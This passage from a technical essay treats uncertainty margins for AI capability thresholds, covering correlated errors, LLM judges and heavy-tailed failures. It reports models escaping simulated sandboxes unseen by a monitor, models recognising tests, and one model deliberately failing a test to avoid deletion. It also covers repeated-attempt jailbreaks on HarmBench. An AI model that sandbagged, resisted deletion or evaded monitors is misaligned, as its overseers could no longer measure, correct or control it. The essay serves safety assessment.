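Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, the amount the result changes when one input changes by one unit. In the running example every c is 1, because all three errors are already in doublings of the time horizon. Suppose a developer knows the elicitation gap only in doublings of training compute. If each doubling of compute lengthened the time horizon by half a doubling, c would be 0.5, and a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings of compute would become 0.8 doublings of time horizon. The developer can measure c by changing one input and holding the others fixed.

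JCGM requires each σ in this formula to be a realistic standard deviation, because a worst-case bound would give a total with no clear meaning. The formula also doesn't work for 95% intervals unless all the errors are normal. So someone setting a margin should pool the standard deviations first and then apply the coverage factor once. Hiding a known bias in a larger standard deviation is bad practice, and JCGM also cautions against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. A developer can use the guide to calculate 1.118, but the choice between 95% and 99.9% coverage depends on how bad it would be to cross the threshold.

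The 1.118 is itself uncertain, since two of the three standard deviations behind it are little more than informed guesses. The guide allows for this through degrees of freedom, a measure of how well someone knows a standard deviation. For n repeated observations the number is n − 1. For a standard deviation based on judgement it is about 1/(2r²), where r is the relative uncertainty of the standard deviation. One that is good to within 25% has 8 degrees of freedom, and one that is good to within 50% has only 2. The effective number for the pooled figure is

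ν = σ⁴ / (σ₁⁴/ν₁ + σ₂⁴/ν₂ + σ₃⁴/ν₃)

If the measurement figure is accurate to within 25% and the other two to within 50%, ν is 1.5625 / 0.2774, or 5.6, which JCGM would round down to 5. The coverage factor now comes from Student's t-distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when ν is small. At 95%, the coverage factor rises from 1.645 to 2.02, and the margin rises from 3.34 doublings to 3.76, which is a factor of 13.5. At 99%, the margin rises much more, from 4.10 doublings to 5.26.

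Better data would recover some of this. If the elicitation figure came from paired tests on five models, it would have 4 degrees of freedom instead of 2, and the margin at 95% would fall from 3.76 to 3.58 even if the tests gave the same standard deviation as the guess.

The guide's tables of coverage factors are for two-sided intervals, so the one-sided factor for 95% is in the column headed 90. The guide's rule of thumb that k = 2 gives about 95% is also two-sided, but for a one-sided margin k = 2 gives about 97.7%.

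### Products of uncertain factors

Estimates of harm often multiply several factors together. For example, the number of times a month that a model gives real help with an attack is the number of attempts (exposure), times the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, times the chance that the model can do what the attacker wants (capability). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

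log₂(harm) = log₂(exposure) + log₂(safeguard failure) + log₂(capability)

As JCGM notes, this step is exact, so errors in doublings can go straight into the pooling formula.

Suppose the 95% intervals extend a factor of 2 each way for capability, 3 for exposure and 10 for safeguard failure. Dividing the base-2 logarithms of these factors by 1.96 gives standard deviations of 0.51, 0.81 and 1.69 doublings, which pool to 1.95. The one-sided 95% margin is then 3.2 doublings, or a factor of about 9. Safeguard failure alone would need a factor of about 7, so the other two errors add little. Multiplying the three separate one-sided 95% margins would give a factor of about 31.

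Working on a log scale creates two problems. First, zero has no logarithm, so a developer who has seen no safeguard failures must use a positive estimate of the failure rate, such as a Bayesian one. Second, the center of a normal distribution on a log scale corresponds to the median on the ordinary scale, which is lower than the mean. Here the expected harm is about 2.5 times the median, so comparing the median with a limit on expected harm makes the system look much safer than it is.

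If the total is a sum of products, as when attackers have several routes to the same harm, taking logarithms does not turn it into a simple sum. A supplement to the guide (ISO, 2008) covers cases where the usual conditions fail or are in doubt. Its method uses the whole distribution of each input and combines the distributions by computer, usually by drawing thousands of random values.

Nuclear engineers also use simulation when safety depends on which equipment is working. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) modelled a leak of reactor coolant with different sets of emergency pumps. With the high-pressure pumps running, the fuel never exceeded the temperature limit. With only the low-pressure pumps, the probability of staying within the limit was 83%. Because there is only a 0.12% chance of having just those pumps, the overall probability was 99.98%. A single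 pooled standard deviation would have hidden the weak case, just as it would hide a broken safeguard.

### Whether three or four errors are enough

Nobody knows the true shape of the elicitation error's distribution. The usual reason for assuming that the total error is normal anyway is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors approaches a normal distribution whatever the shapes of their individual distributions. Fewer errors are needed for a good approximation when they are similar in size and close to normal themselves.

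The sum of very few errors can be close to normal. In JCGM's example, three errors have flat distributions of equal width, meaning every value between two bounds is equally likely. The central 95% of their sum lies within 1.94 standard deviations of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. For 99%, the figures are 2.38 and 2.58, so the normal factor is slightly too cautious. But these errors are equal in size, symmetric and bounded, and those of an AI evaluation may be none of these.

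The safeguard described earlier had a 10% chance of failing and adding four doublings of harmful output, which gave a bias of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the limit is on harmful output, and that output doubles whenever ability does, the safeguard becomes a fourth error. The biases then add up to 1.9, the pooled standard deviation is 1.64, and the margin at 95% is 4.6 doublings.

If the first three errors are normal, the true value exceeds this margin 8% of the time instead of 5%. A margin meant to hold 99% of the time fails 4% of the time, and one meant to hold 99.9% of the time fails almost 1%, more than nine times as often as intended. The pooled standard deviation is correct because all four errors are independent with finite variances, so the mistake is entirely in the coverage factor. The safeguard error makes up 54% of the variance, and adding three normal errors to it isn't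 enough to make the total close to normal.

JCGM lists four conditions under which it is reasonable to assume normality and use a standard coverage factor: a significant number of inputs have well-behaved distributions, they contribute comparable amounts of uncertainty, a linear formula is adequate, and the effective degrees of freedom exceed about 10. The running example clearly meets only the third. A linear formula is adequate because the example is expressed in doublings, but it has only three inputs, one of them contributes half of the variance, and there are fewer than six degrees of freedom.

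The figure of 3.34 doublings is still a reasonable first estimate for a 95% target, where moderate departures from normality usually change the answer by a few tenths of a doubling. The figures for 99% and 99.9% deserve much less trust. Even for ordinary laboratory measurements, JCGM considers intervals of 99% and above especially hard to justify, because people know so little about the extremes of the error distributions.

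### Radiotherapy margins and repeated errors

Radiotherapy planners have a well-established margin that doesn't treat all errors alike. They aim the full dose at an area slightly larger than the target, in case the target isn't quite where they think it is. Van Herk and colleagues presented a formula in 2000 for how much larger the area should be, and its simplified form is

margin = 2.5 × Σ + 0.7 × σ

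Here Σ is the spread of systematic errors, which happen during preparation and affect every treatment session. σ is the spread of random errors, which differ from one session to the next. Planners pool the errors within each group by root-sum-of-squares before applying the weights. The aim is for 90% of patients to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the target.

Systematic errors get more than three times the weight because they never average out. If a doctor draws the outline of a tumour too small, the same part of it may get less than the full dose at every session. Random shifts mostly blur the dose. The factor of 2.5 also reflects that a target can be off in any of three dimensions. In one dimension, a one-sided 90% margin would need a factor of only 1.28, so 2.5 is not suitable for a margin for AI capability.

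Moran, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins using the 2020 BIR IGRT geometric*, applied a fuller version of the formula to prostate treatment at an Irish hospital. Toward the head, the systematic spread was 2.58 mm and the random spread 2.26 mm. The two are nearly equal, but systematic errors accounted for 6.45 mm of the 7.54 mm margin. The largest systematic error, 1.94 mm, came from outlining the prostate. Removing it would cut the margin by about 2.2 mm, while removing the machine's systematic error of 0.82 mm would cut it by about 0.3 mm.

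All three errors in the running example are systematic in this sense. The error from a poor test setup or a low growth forecast lasts for the whole approval period, however many queries the model answers. Random variation between queries may warrant a lower weight if the limit is on the monthly average, but not if a single failure could cause the harm.

Hospitals increasingly use AI to draw the outlines, which may change which group the outlining error belongs to. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff redraw the target at each session, often with AI help. *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* suggests that the outlining error may then become more random, although the original outlines can still influence the new ones. If the error at the Irish hospital became fully random, the margin towards the head would fall from 7.5 mm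 to about 6 mm, but it would not fall if the AI made the same mistake at every session.

No published version of the formula seems to have a separate term for AI outlining. Researchers have instead tested AI outlines with margins of a fixed width. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* studied bladder cancer and found that, with a 3 mm margin, 38% of the areas the worse algorithm had left out received too little dose. After physicians corrected the outlines, the share was 23% with the same margin, 15% with 5 mm and 8% with 7 mm. These areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target.

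A developer who wanted to add an AI term would need its standard deviation, and the usual way of measuring outlining error could mislead. Moran and colleagues estimated outlining error from how much two doctors' outlines differed. According to *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a systematic review, doctors agree more closely when software draws the first version. But they may agree because they all started from the same wrong outline, which would shrink the measured spread without reducing the error. Similarly, three teams that test an AI model with the same scaffold and prompts will probably report similar scores, but their agreement would be almost no evidence about the elicitation gap.

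## Checking whether the errors are independent

The margin of 3.34 doublings in the running example assumes that the three errors are uncorrelated. If a test that reads too low tends to come with a growth forecast that is too low, the errors cancel less often, and the products that dropped out of the variance formula have to go back in:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + 2ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + 2ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃

Each ρ is the correlation between two errors, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5 for every pair, the extra terms are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48, and the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.43. The pooled standard deviation is then 1.559, and the margin at 95% becomes

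1.5 + 1.645 × 1.559 = 4.06 doublings

or a factor of about 17 instead of 10. That is almost the 4.10 doublings that independent errors would need for a 99% target. A developer who keeps 3.34 doublings when the correlations are really 0.5 has a 12% chance of crossing the threshold instead of the intended 5%.

### Common causes in AI assessment

Errors usually correlate because they share a cause, such as the set of tasks used for measurement. METR measures the newest model's time horizon with the same tasks it used for the other horizons in its growth trend. If the longest tasks are shorter than METR thinks, it overestimates both the newest model's horizon and the growth rate fitted through it.

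The errors may also be correlated because the researchers who try to draw out a model's full ability often red-team its safeguards too. If they don't know about a prompting technique, they will underestimate the model's ability and miss attacks that use the technique.

A change in the pace of progress can make every forecast wrong at once. If AI research speeds up, as METR found at Anthropic, models improve faster than the growth forecast. New techniques also appear faster, so the testers' setup falls further behind the best one available, which widens the elicitation gap. Attackers get better tools too, so safeguards fail sooner.

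When the limit is on harmful output, the model's ability is a common cause of error, because a more capable model may be better at getting past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual protections, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a developer who has underestimated a model's ability has probably overestimated the monitor too.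 In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Correlations can also be negative. If a developer counts a new tool as growth when it belongs to the elicitation gap, one error goes up and the other goes down by the same amount. A correlation of −0.5 between the growth and elicitation errors alone would cut the margin to 2.94 doublings. The developer should have good evidence before using this smaller margin, since the causes above mostly push the errors in the same direction.

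### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. 凤凰网 reports that in one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's own audits, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic does acknowledge that the suspicion makes behaviour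 in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Evidence from other models suggests that both errors go in the unsafe direction. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, so the test underestimated its ability. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that, in behaviour tests, removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. So a model that recognises the test can look both weaker and better behaved than it is.

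Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model holds back in tests, and that if it does, its ability is one doubling higher than measured and its safeguards are two doublings weaker. A developer who treats these errors as independent puts the chance of both at 1%, so a margin of two doublings would meet a 95% target. But the errors have the same cause, so they occur together 10% of the time, and the developer needs a margin of three. Entering evaluation awareness as one error source with an effect of three doublings is simpler than guessing the correlation between two sources.

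A developer could estimate the effects by running the ability tests and the safeguard tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness. Counting how often the model mentions a test would not be enough. IAPS cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

### Correlated mistakes between AI models

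AISI notes that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another. They also use models to grade tests. A second model is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

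| Dataset | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two average models from different companies and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models also had more similar errors in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

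Some of this agreement can arise without any link between the models, because a question may have one especially plausible wrong answer. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so a developer cannot use 0.60 as ρ in the pooling formula. But for someone who uses one model to grade another, a plausible wrong answer causes the same problem as a shared training set. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

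The correlation formula shows how little extra judges can add. If k judges have equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

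A statistical model can match the correlation between every pair of error sources and still underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 maths problems. A statistical model based on the normal distribution, fitted to the correlation between every pair, predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of the problems. They were all wrong on 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, but the lower end of the 95% interval, 3.0%, is still above the prediction. The result suggests a cause that affects all the language models at once, which correlations between pairs cannot capture.

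Programs written by language models also tend to fail the same tests. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂/T shared failures, so two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one failure. The programs in the study shared far more than independence predicts. Taking the majority result of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure was below 30%.

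Mixing models helps, but buying them from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different vendor names weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same test suites.

### Redundancy in a multi-agent system

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how much redundancy helps in a working system. Three AI agents, each running on a different model, read the same European Chemicals Agency page about a substance and listed its official hazard statements. The system kept each statement that a majority of the agents reported. The team ran each agent ten times on nine substances.

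Their calculation treats any two agents failing as a failure of the system, which is slightly pessimistic because the two might omit different statements. It also allows the voting step to fail:

chance of system failure = v + (1 − v) × chance that at least two agents fail

Here v is the chance that the voting step fails, so adding agents cannot bring the total below v. To model shared causes of failure, Tunctürk and colleagues used the beta-factor method from reliability engineering. They assumed that some fraction of the best agent's failures comes from causes that make all three agents fail at once, and that the remaining failures are independent.

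| System | Chance of failure per substance |
|---|---|
| Best agent alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle agent alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Worst agent alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, no shared cause | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, all of the best agent's failures shared | 3.6% to 7.2% |
| Majority vote, voting step fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |

The first two majority-vote rows assume that the voting step fails 0.1% of the time. The ranges come from varying the starting assumptions of a Bayesian analysis and do not include sampling error. Voting was much safer than relying on the worst agent, but it did not clearly beat the best one. When the voting step fails 5% of the time, voting was hardly better than the middle agent.

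The shared cause makes little difference here because the method limits it to the best agent's failure rate, which is tiny. The vote mostly fails when the two weaker agents fail together, and the method treats their failures as almost independent. On that assumption, they would fail together 4% to 6% of the time for substances with several hazard statements. If the middle agent failed only when the worst one did, the figure would be 10% to 13%. In the runs, independence predicted about three joint failures and none occurred. But one agent failed on only one of the seven substances and the other on only three, so there was a good chance of no overlap anyway.

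Tunctürk and colleagues first assumed that 20% of requests would be for substances with a single hazard statement, on which no agent failed. To account for uncertainty about usage, they then let that share vary from 5% to 35%. This widened the range for the majority vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, now running from about 2.9% to 6.7%. Uncertainty about the agents still accounted for most of the width.

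Usage is also a common cause, because harder requests make every agent more likely to fail. At the low end of the ranges, multiplying the two weaker agents' overall failure rates gives a 2.8% chance that both fail. Multiplying separately for easy and hard substances and then combining the results gives 3.5%, even though the agents are independent within each group. A developer should therefore compare failures within groups of similar difficulty, then weight the groups by expected use.

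These figures are imprecise because there were only nine substances. When the team counted each substance once instead of ten times, the range was 0.4% to 34% for the best agent and 5% to 41% for the vote.

### A margin that holds under any dependence

A developer who cannot estimate the correlations between the three errors can set an allowance for each and use the sum as the margin. The total error can exceed this margin only if at least one error exceeds its own allowance. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most the sum of the three errors' separate probabilities of exceeding their allowances, however the errors are related.

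To keep the total at 5%, the developer can give each error a third of it, or 1.67%. If each error is normal, the coverage factor for 1.67% is 2.128, and the margin is

1.5 + 2.128 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 5.54 doublings

or a factor of about 47. Dividing the 5% equally is not quite optimal, but the best division would save only about 0.02 doublings.

This margin is larger than the 4.63 doublings for perfectly correlated errors, which is possible only if the errors are not jointly normal. Errors are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them is normal. The pooled standard deviation then determines the margin, and it can't exceed the sum of the separate standard deviations, 1.9, which it reaches when the errors are perfectly correlated.

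Errors that are normal one by one need not be jointly normal, and then a different pattern can be worse. An example with two safeguards shows why. Each has a 4% chance of failing, and a failure adds four doublings of harmful output. If they always fail together, both hold 96% of the time, so a 95% target requires no margin for them at all. If they never fail together, one of them fails 8% of the time, and the same target requires four doublings. The second case is worse for this target even though the correlation is slightly negative. (The first case is worse for anyone who cares about the size of the disaster, since it adds eight doublings when it happens.)

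Something similar can happen with normal errors. When all three are perfectly correlated, their most extreme values occur in the same few cases, where the total far exceeds the limit. Spreading those values over more cases can make the total exceed the limit more often.

Risk managers in finance have often made the mistake of believing that perfect correlation is the worst case. Embrechts and Höing call this belief "Fallacy 3", a label from an earlier paper. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces such errors to treating all risks as if they were jointly normal. According to *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023), standard capital rules for banks and insurers also assume that correlations are enough to describe dependence.

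The figure of 5.54 is an upper limit, and the true worst case is somewhat lower. Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard, in *Model Risk Management*, give another simple bound: the sum of the averages of each error's worst 5% of values. For normal errors, each average is 2.063 standard deviations above the bias, so the margin is 5.42 doublings. A developer who wants a closer figure can use the rearrangement algorithm, a numerical method described in *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015). All these figures assume that each error is normal, and a margin for errors of unknown shape has to be larger.

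### Practical checks

The most direct check is to compare past errors. For each earlier model, the developer records how far the measurement, the growth forecast and the elicitation estimate were from what later turned out to be true, then calculates the correlation between each pair of errors across the models. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Even if the observed correlation is zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.63, and at 0.63 for every pair the margin would be 4.22 doublings. Examining the largest errors individually can also help, since a single event that threw off all three estimates may reveal a cause that the average correlation doesn't show.

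The second check works without any record. The developer lists every input to the assessment, including tasks, prompts, tools, staff, grading models and forecasts, and marks which errors each one could affect. An input with two or more marks is a possible common cause. Its effect on the correlation between two errors is

ρ = (s₁ × s₂) / (σ₁ × σ₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations that the shared input contributes to each error, both in the same direction. If the choice of tasks contributes 0.3 doublings to both the measurement error and the growth error, the correlation is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. The developer can also remove the link, for example by having a second team with its own tools do the red-teaming. That often costs less than the extra margin.

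Finally, the developer recalculates the margin at several correlations. For the running example, with a 95% target and a 32-hour threshold, the results are:

| Correlation between each pair | Margin in doublings | As a factor | Highest acceptable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.34 | 10 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 0.25 | 3.73 | 13 | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4.06 | 17 | 1 hour 55 minutes |
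| 0.75 | 4.36 | 21 | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 1 | 4.63 | 25 | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| Any dependence (union bound) | 5.54 | 47 | 41 minutes |

The 8-hour model fails in every row, so its developer doesn't need to know the correlations. A model with a measured horizon of 1 hour passes in every row but the last. A model with a horizon of 2 hours 30 minutes passes only if the correlations are below about 0.2, and its developer could not establish that from a record of ten past models.

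## Where heavy tails appear in AI failures

Even the most cautious margin in the running example, 5.54 doublings, assumes that each error is normally distributed. Under a normal distribution, a value falls more than five standard deviations from the mean less than once in a million times. But *Not Normal* (2016), which compared repeated measurements of the same quantities in fields including physics and medicine, found disagreements of that size up to 100,000 times more often than a normal distribution predicts.

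The best-known heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

for any x above a minimum m. The exponent α is the tail index. With an index of 2, one value in 100 is more than ten times the minimum. With an index of 1, one in ten is. Below 2 the variance is infinite, and below 1 the mean is too.

When people sometimes call AI failure rates heavy-tailed, they usually mean one of three things. The probability of failure may differ between queries by many orders of magnitude. The severity of a failure, meaning the harm it does, may range from trivial to disastrous. Or a single cause, such as a faulty update, may set off anything from one failure to millions. A failure rate itself can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

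### Queries that fail far more often than others

Suppose one query in 10,000 is bad, meaning that the system fails on it half the time, and that the system fails on any other query with a probability of one in ten million. If a developer tests 1,000 random queries, the chance that none of them is bad is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Yet a million deployed queries will include about 100 bad ones, which cause about 50 failures, while all the other queries together cause about 0.1.

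The test does not mislead a developer who runs each query once and interprets the result correctly. The average failure rate is about one in 20,000, and 1,000 tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.30%, which is 60 times higher. Repeating the same queries can produce a bound that is too low. If the developer runs each one 1,000 times, there is about an 82% chance that none of the million runs fails. Treating these as a million independent tests would put the upper bound at three in a million, but the true rate is 17 times that. Only new queries help, and it takes about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad query.

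These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that real systems can be very uneven. It comes from studies that give language models many attempts at each problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain a puzzle in two of them. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is

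(1 − p)^k

which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the earlier studies had found that, averaged over a whole set of problems, the shortfall from complete success shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. One study covered mathematics. The other counted how often repeated attempts got a model to comply with harmful requests.

The share of problems left unsolved falls slowly because some problems are much harder than others. The model soon solves the easy ones, so the average then depends mostly on problems where p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is tiny. If p is one half for every problem, about one in 1,000 remains unsolved after 10 attempts and practically none after 100. If p instead ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the average success rate on a first attempt is still one half, but the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is one in 11 after 10 attempts and one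 in 101 after 100.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, for large k, the average shortfall follows k^(−b) if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more problems with very low p. When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the shortfall. The average number of attempts needed for one success, 1/p, has a true heavy tail, which follows a power law with index b.

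Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against the data from both earlier studies. The data covered the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems, and Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On each problem and prompt, the shortfall fell exponentially, as expected from the formula. Across problems and prompts, the distribution of p usually resembled a power law near zero.

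Llama 3 8B did not fit this pattern. Its safeguards gave way soonest, and every harmful prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts. Because it had no group of very resistant prompts, it had the lightest tail of the models, and the attackers' average success rose faster than any power law.

The evidence for the power law is weakest for prompts with very low success rates, where it matters most. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, nobody can tell a success rate of one in 100,000 from one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues know how many prompts have success rates too low to measure, but they infer the distribution's shape there from a fitted curve. They also suspect that benchmark designers produce such patterns by deliberately spreading out the difficulty of their problems, and that researchers pay more attention to data that contain a power law. Ordinary users' queries may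 be distributed differently.

The study also covers the opposite end of the range from the example of the million deployed queries. It shows that many prompts almost never succeed, whereas a deployed system's failures come mainly from the few queries that fail often. A developer can conclude from the study that failure probabilities vary enormously, but can't use it to estimate how many dangerous queries are mixed in with ordinary ones.

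### Rare situations on the road

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about self-driving cars in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. According to the summary in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. Later that year, Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

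| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| After a billion test miles, engineers have seen | All kinds, about 10 times each | About 1% of kinds |
| After they fix everything they have seen, a surprise occurs | Almost never | Every 1.01 million miles |

A billion miles of driving, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, improves safety by only 1% for the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. This calculation doesn't involve a power law, since the kinds of surprise in each column are equally rare. The improvement is small because there are so many kinds. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides.

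Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.21 for human drivers on similar roads. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

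The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 31 million miles to one per 440 million. Even the highest rate in that range is well below the human rate of about one per 5 million miles, so the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain.

Even so, new kinds of failure kept appearing. In spring 2026, after more than 170 million driverless miles, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because their software could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). It issued another recall after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). At the end of November, it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for further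 problems with closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Koopman's calculation assumes that every fix works, which may be too generous. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the US road safety regulator is reviewing that fix because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

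The calculation is also too pessimistic because it assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A car that learns to handle one flooded road will probably do better on others. If each fix removed 50 related kinds, a billion test miles would halve the rate of surprises instead of cutting it by 1%. The reduction therefore depends heavily on how well the system generalises, which the number of miles driven does not measure.

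In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that there are too many rare situations to catch them all, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a car should respond differently to a stop sign fixed in the ground with a pedestrian's hand resting on it than to one held by a construction worker. He thinks companies have already conceded the point by employing remote assistants, people who advise the car when its confidence is low. Waymo's record is therefore the record of cars and people together, within limits the company sets on where and when the cars drive. The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

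The road data support Koopman's view that surprises will keep appearing for some time, but they are evidence against the stronger conclusion that such a system cannot be safer than a human driver in the meantime.

### How severe the failures are

A model that gives the wrong publication date and a model that invents a court ruling have each made one error. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure the difference. He put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other AI models scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for outright fabrication, in steps of half a point, and three human experts checked a sample of 519. Wang then fitted five types of distribution to each model's errors:

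| Best-fitting distribution | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | 13 |
| Truncated power law | 4 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Power law | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0 |

Under an exponential distribution, the number of errors falls by the same factor with each equal step up the scale. Under a stretched exponential, that factor changes from step to step. A truncated power law starts as a power law and then falls off exponentially.

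Wang calls 17 of the models heavy-tailed, but acknowledges that a distribution on a scale ending at 4 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. He means that, within the scale, higher severities become rarer more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution. The table alone does not show that the 17 models meet this looser definition, because a stretched exponential can fall faster or slower than an ordinary one, depending on its exponent.

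A bounded scale is more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B were both wrong on 58.6% of the questions, many of which were designed to provoke errors. On scores that reflect the human ratings, the number of errors fell with each extra point of severity, by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 for Ministral 14B. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different rates of decline. With scores from AI judges alone, 31 pairs did.

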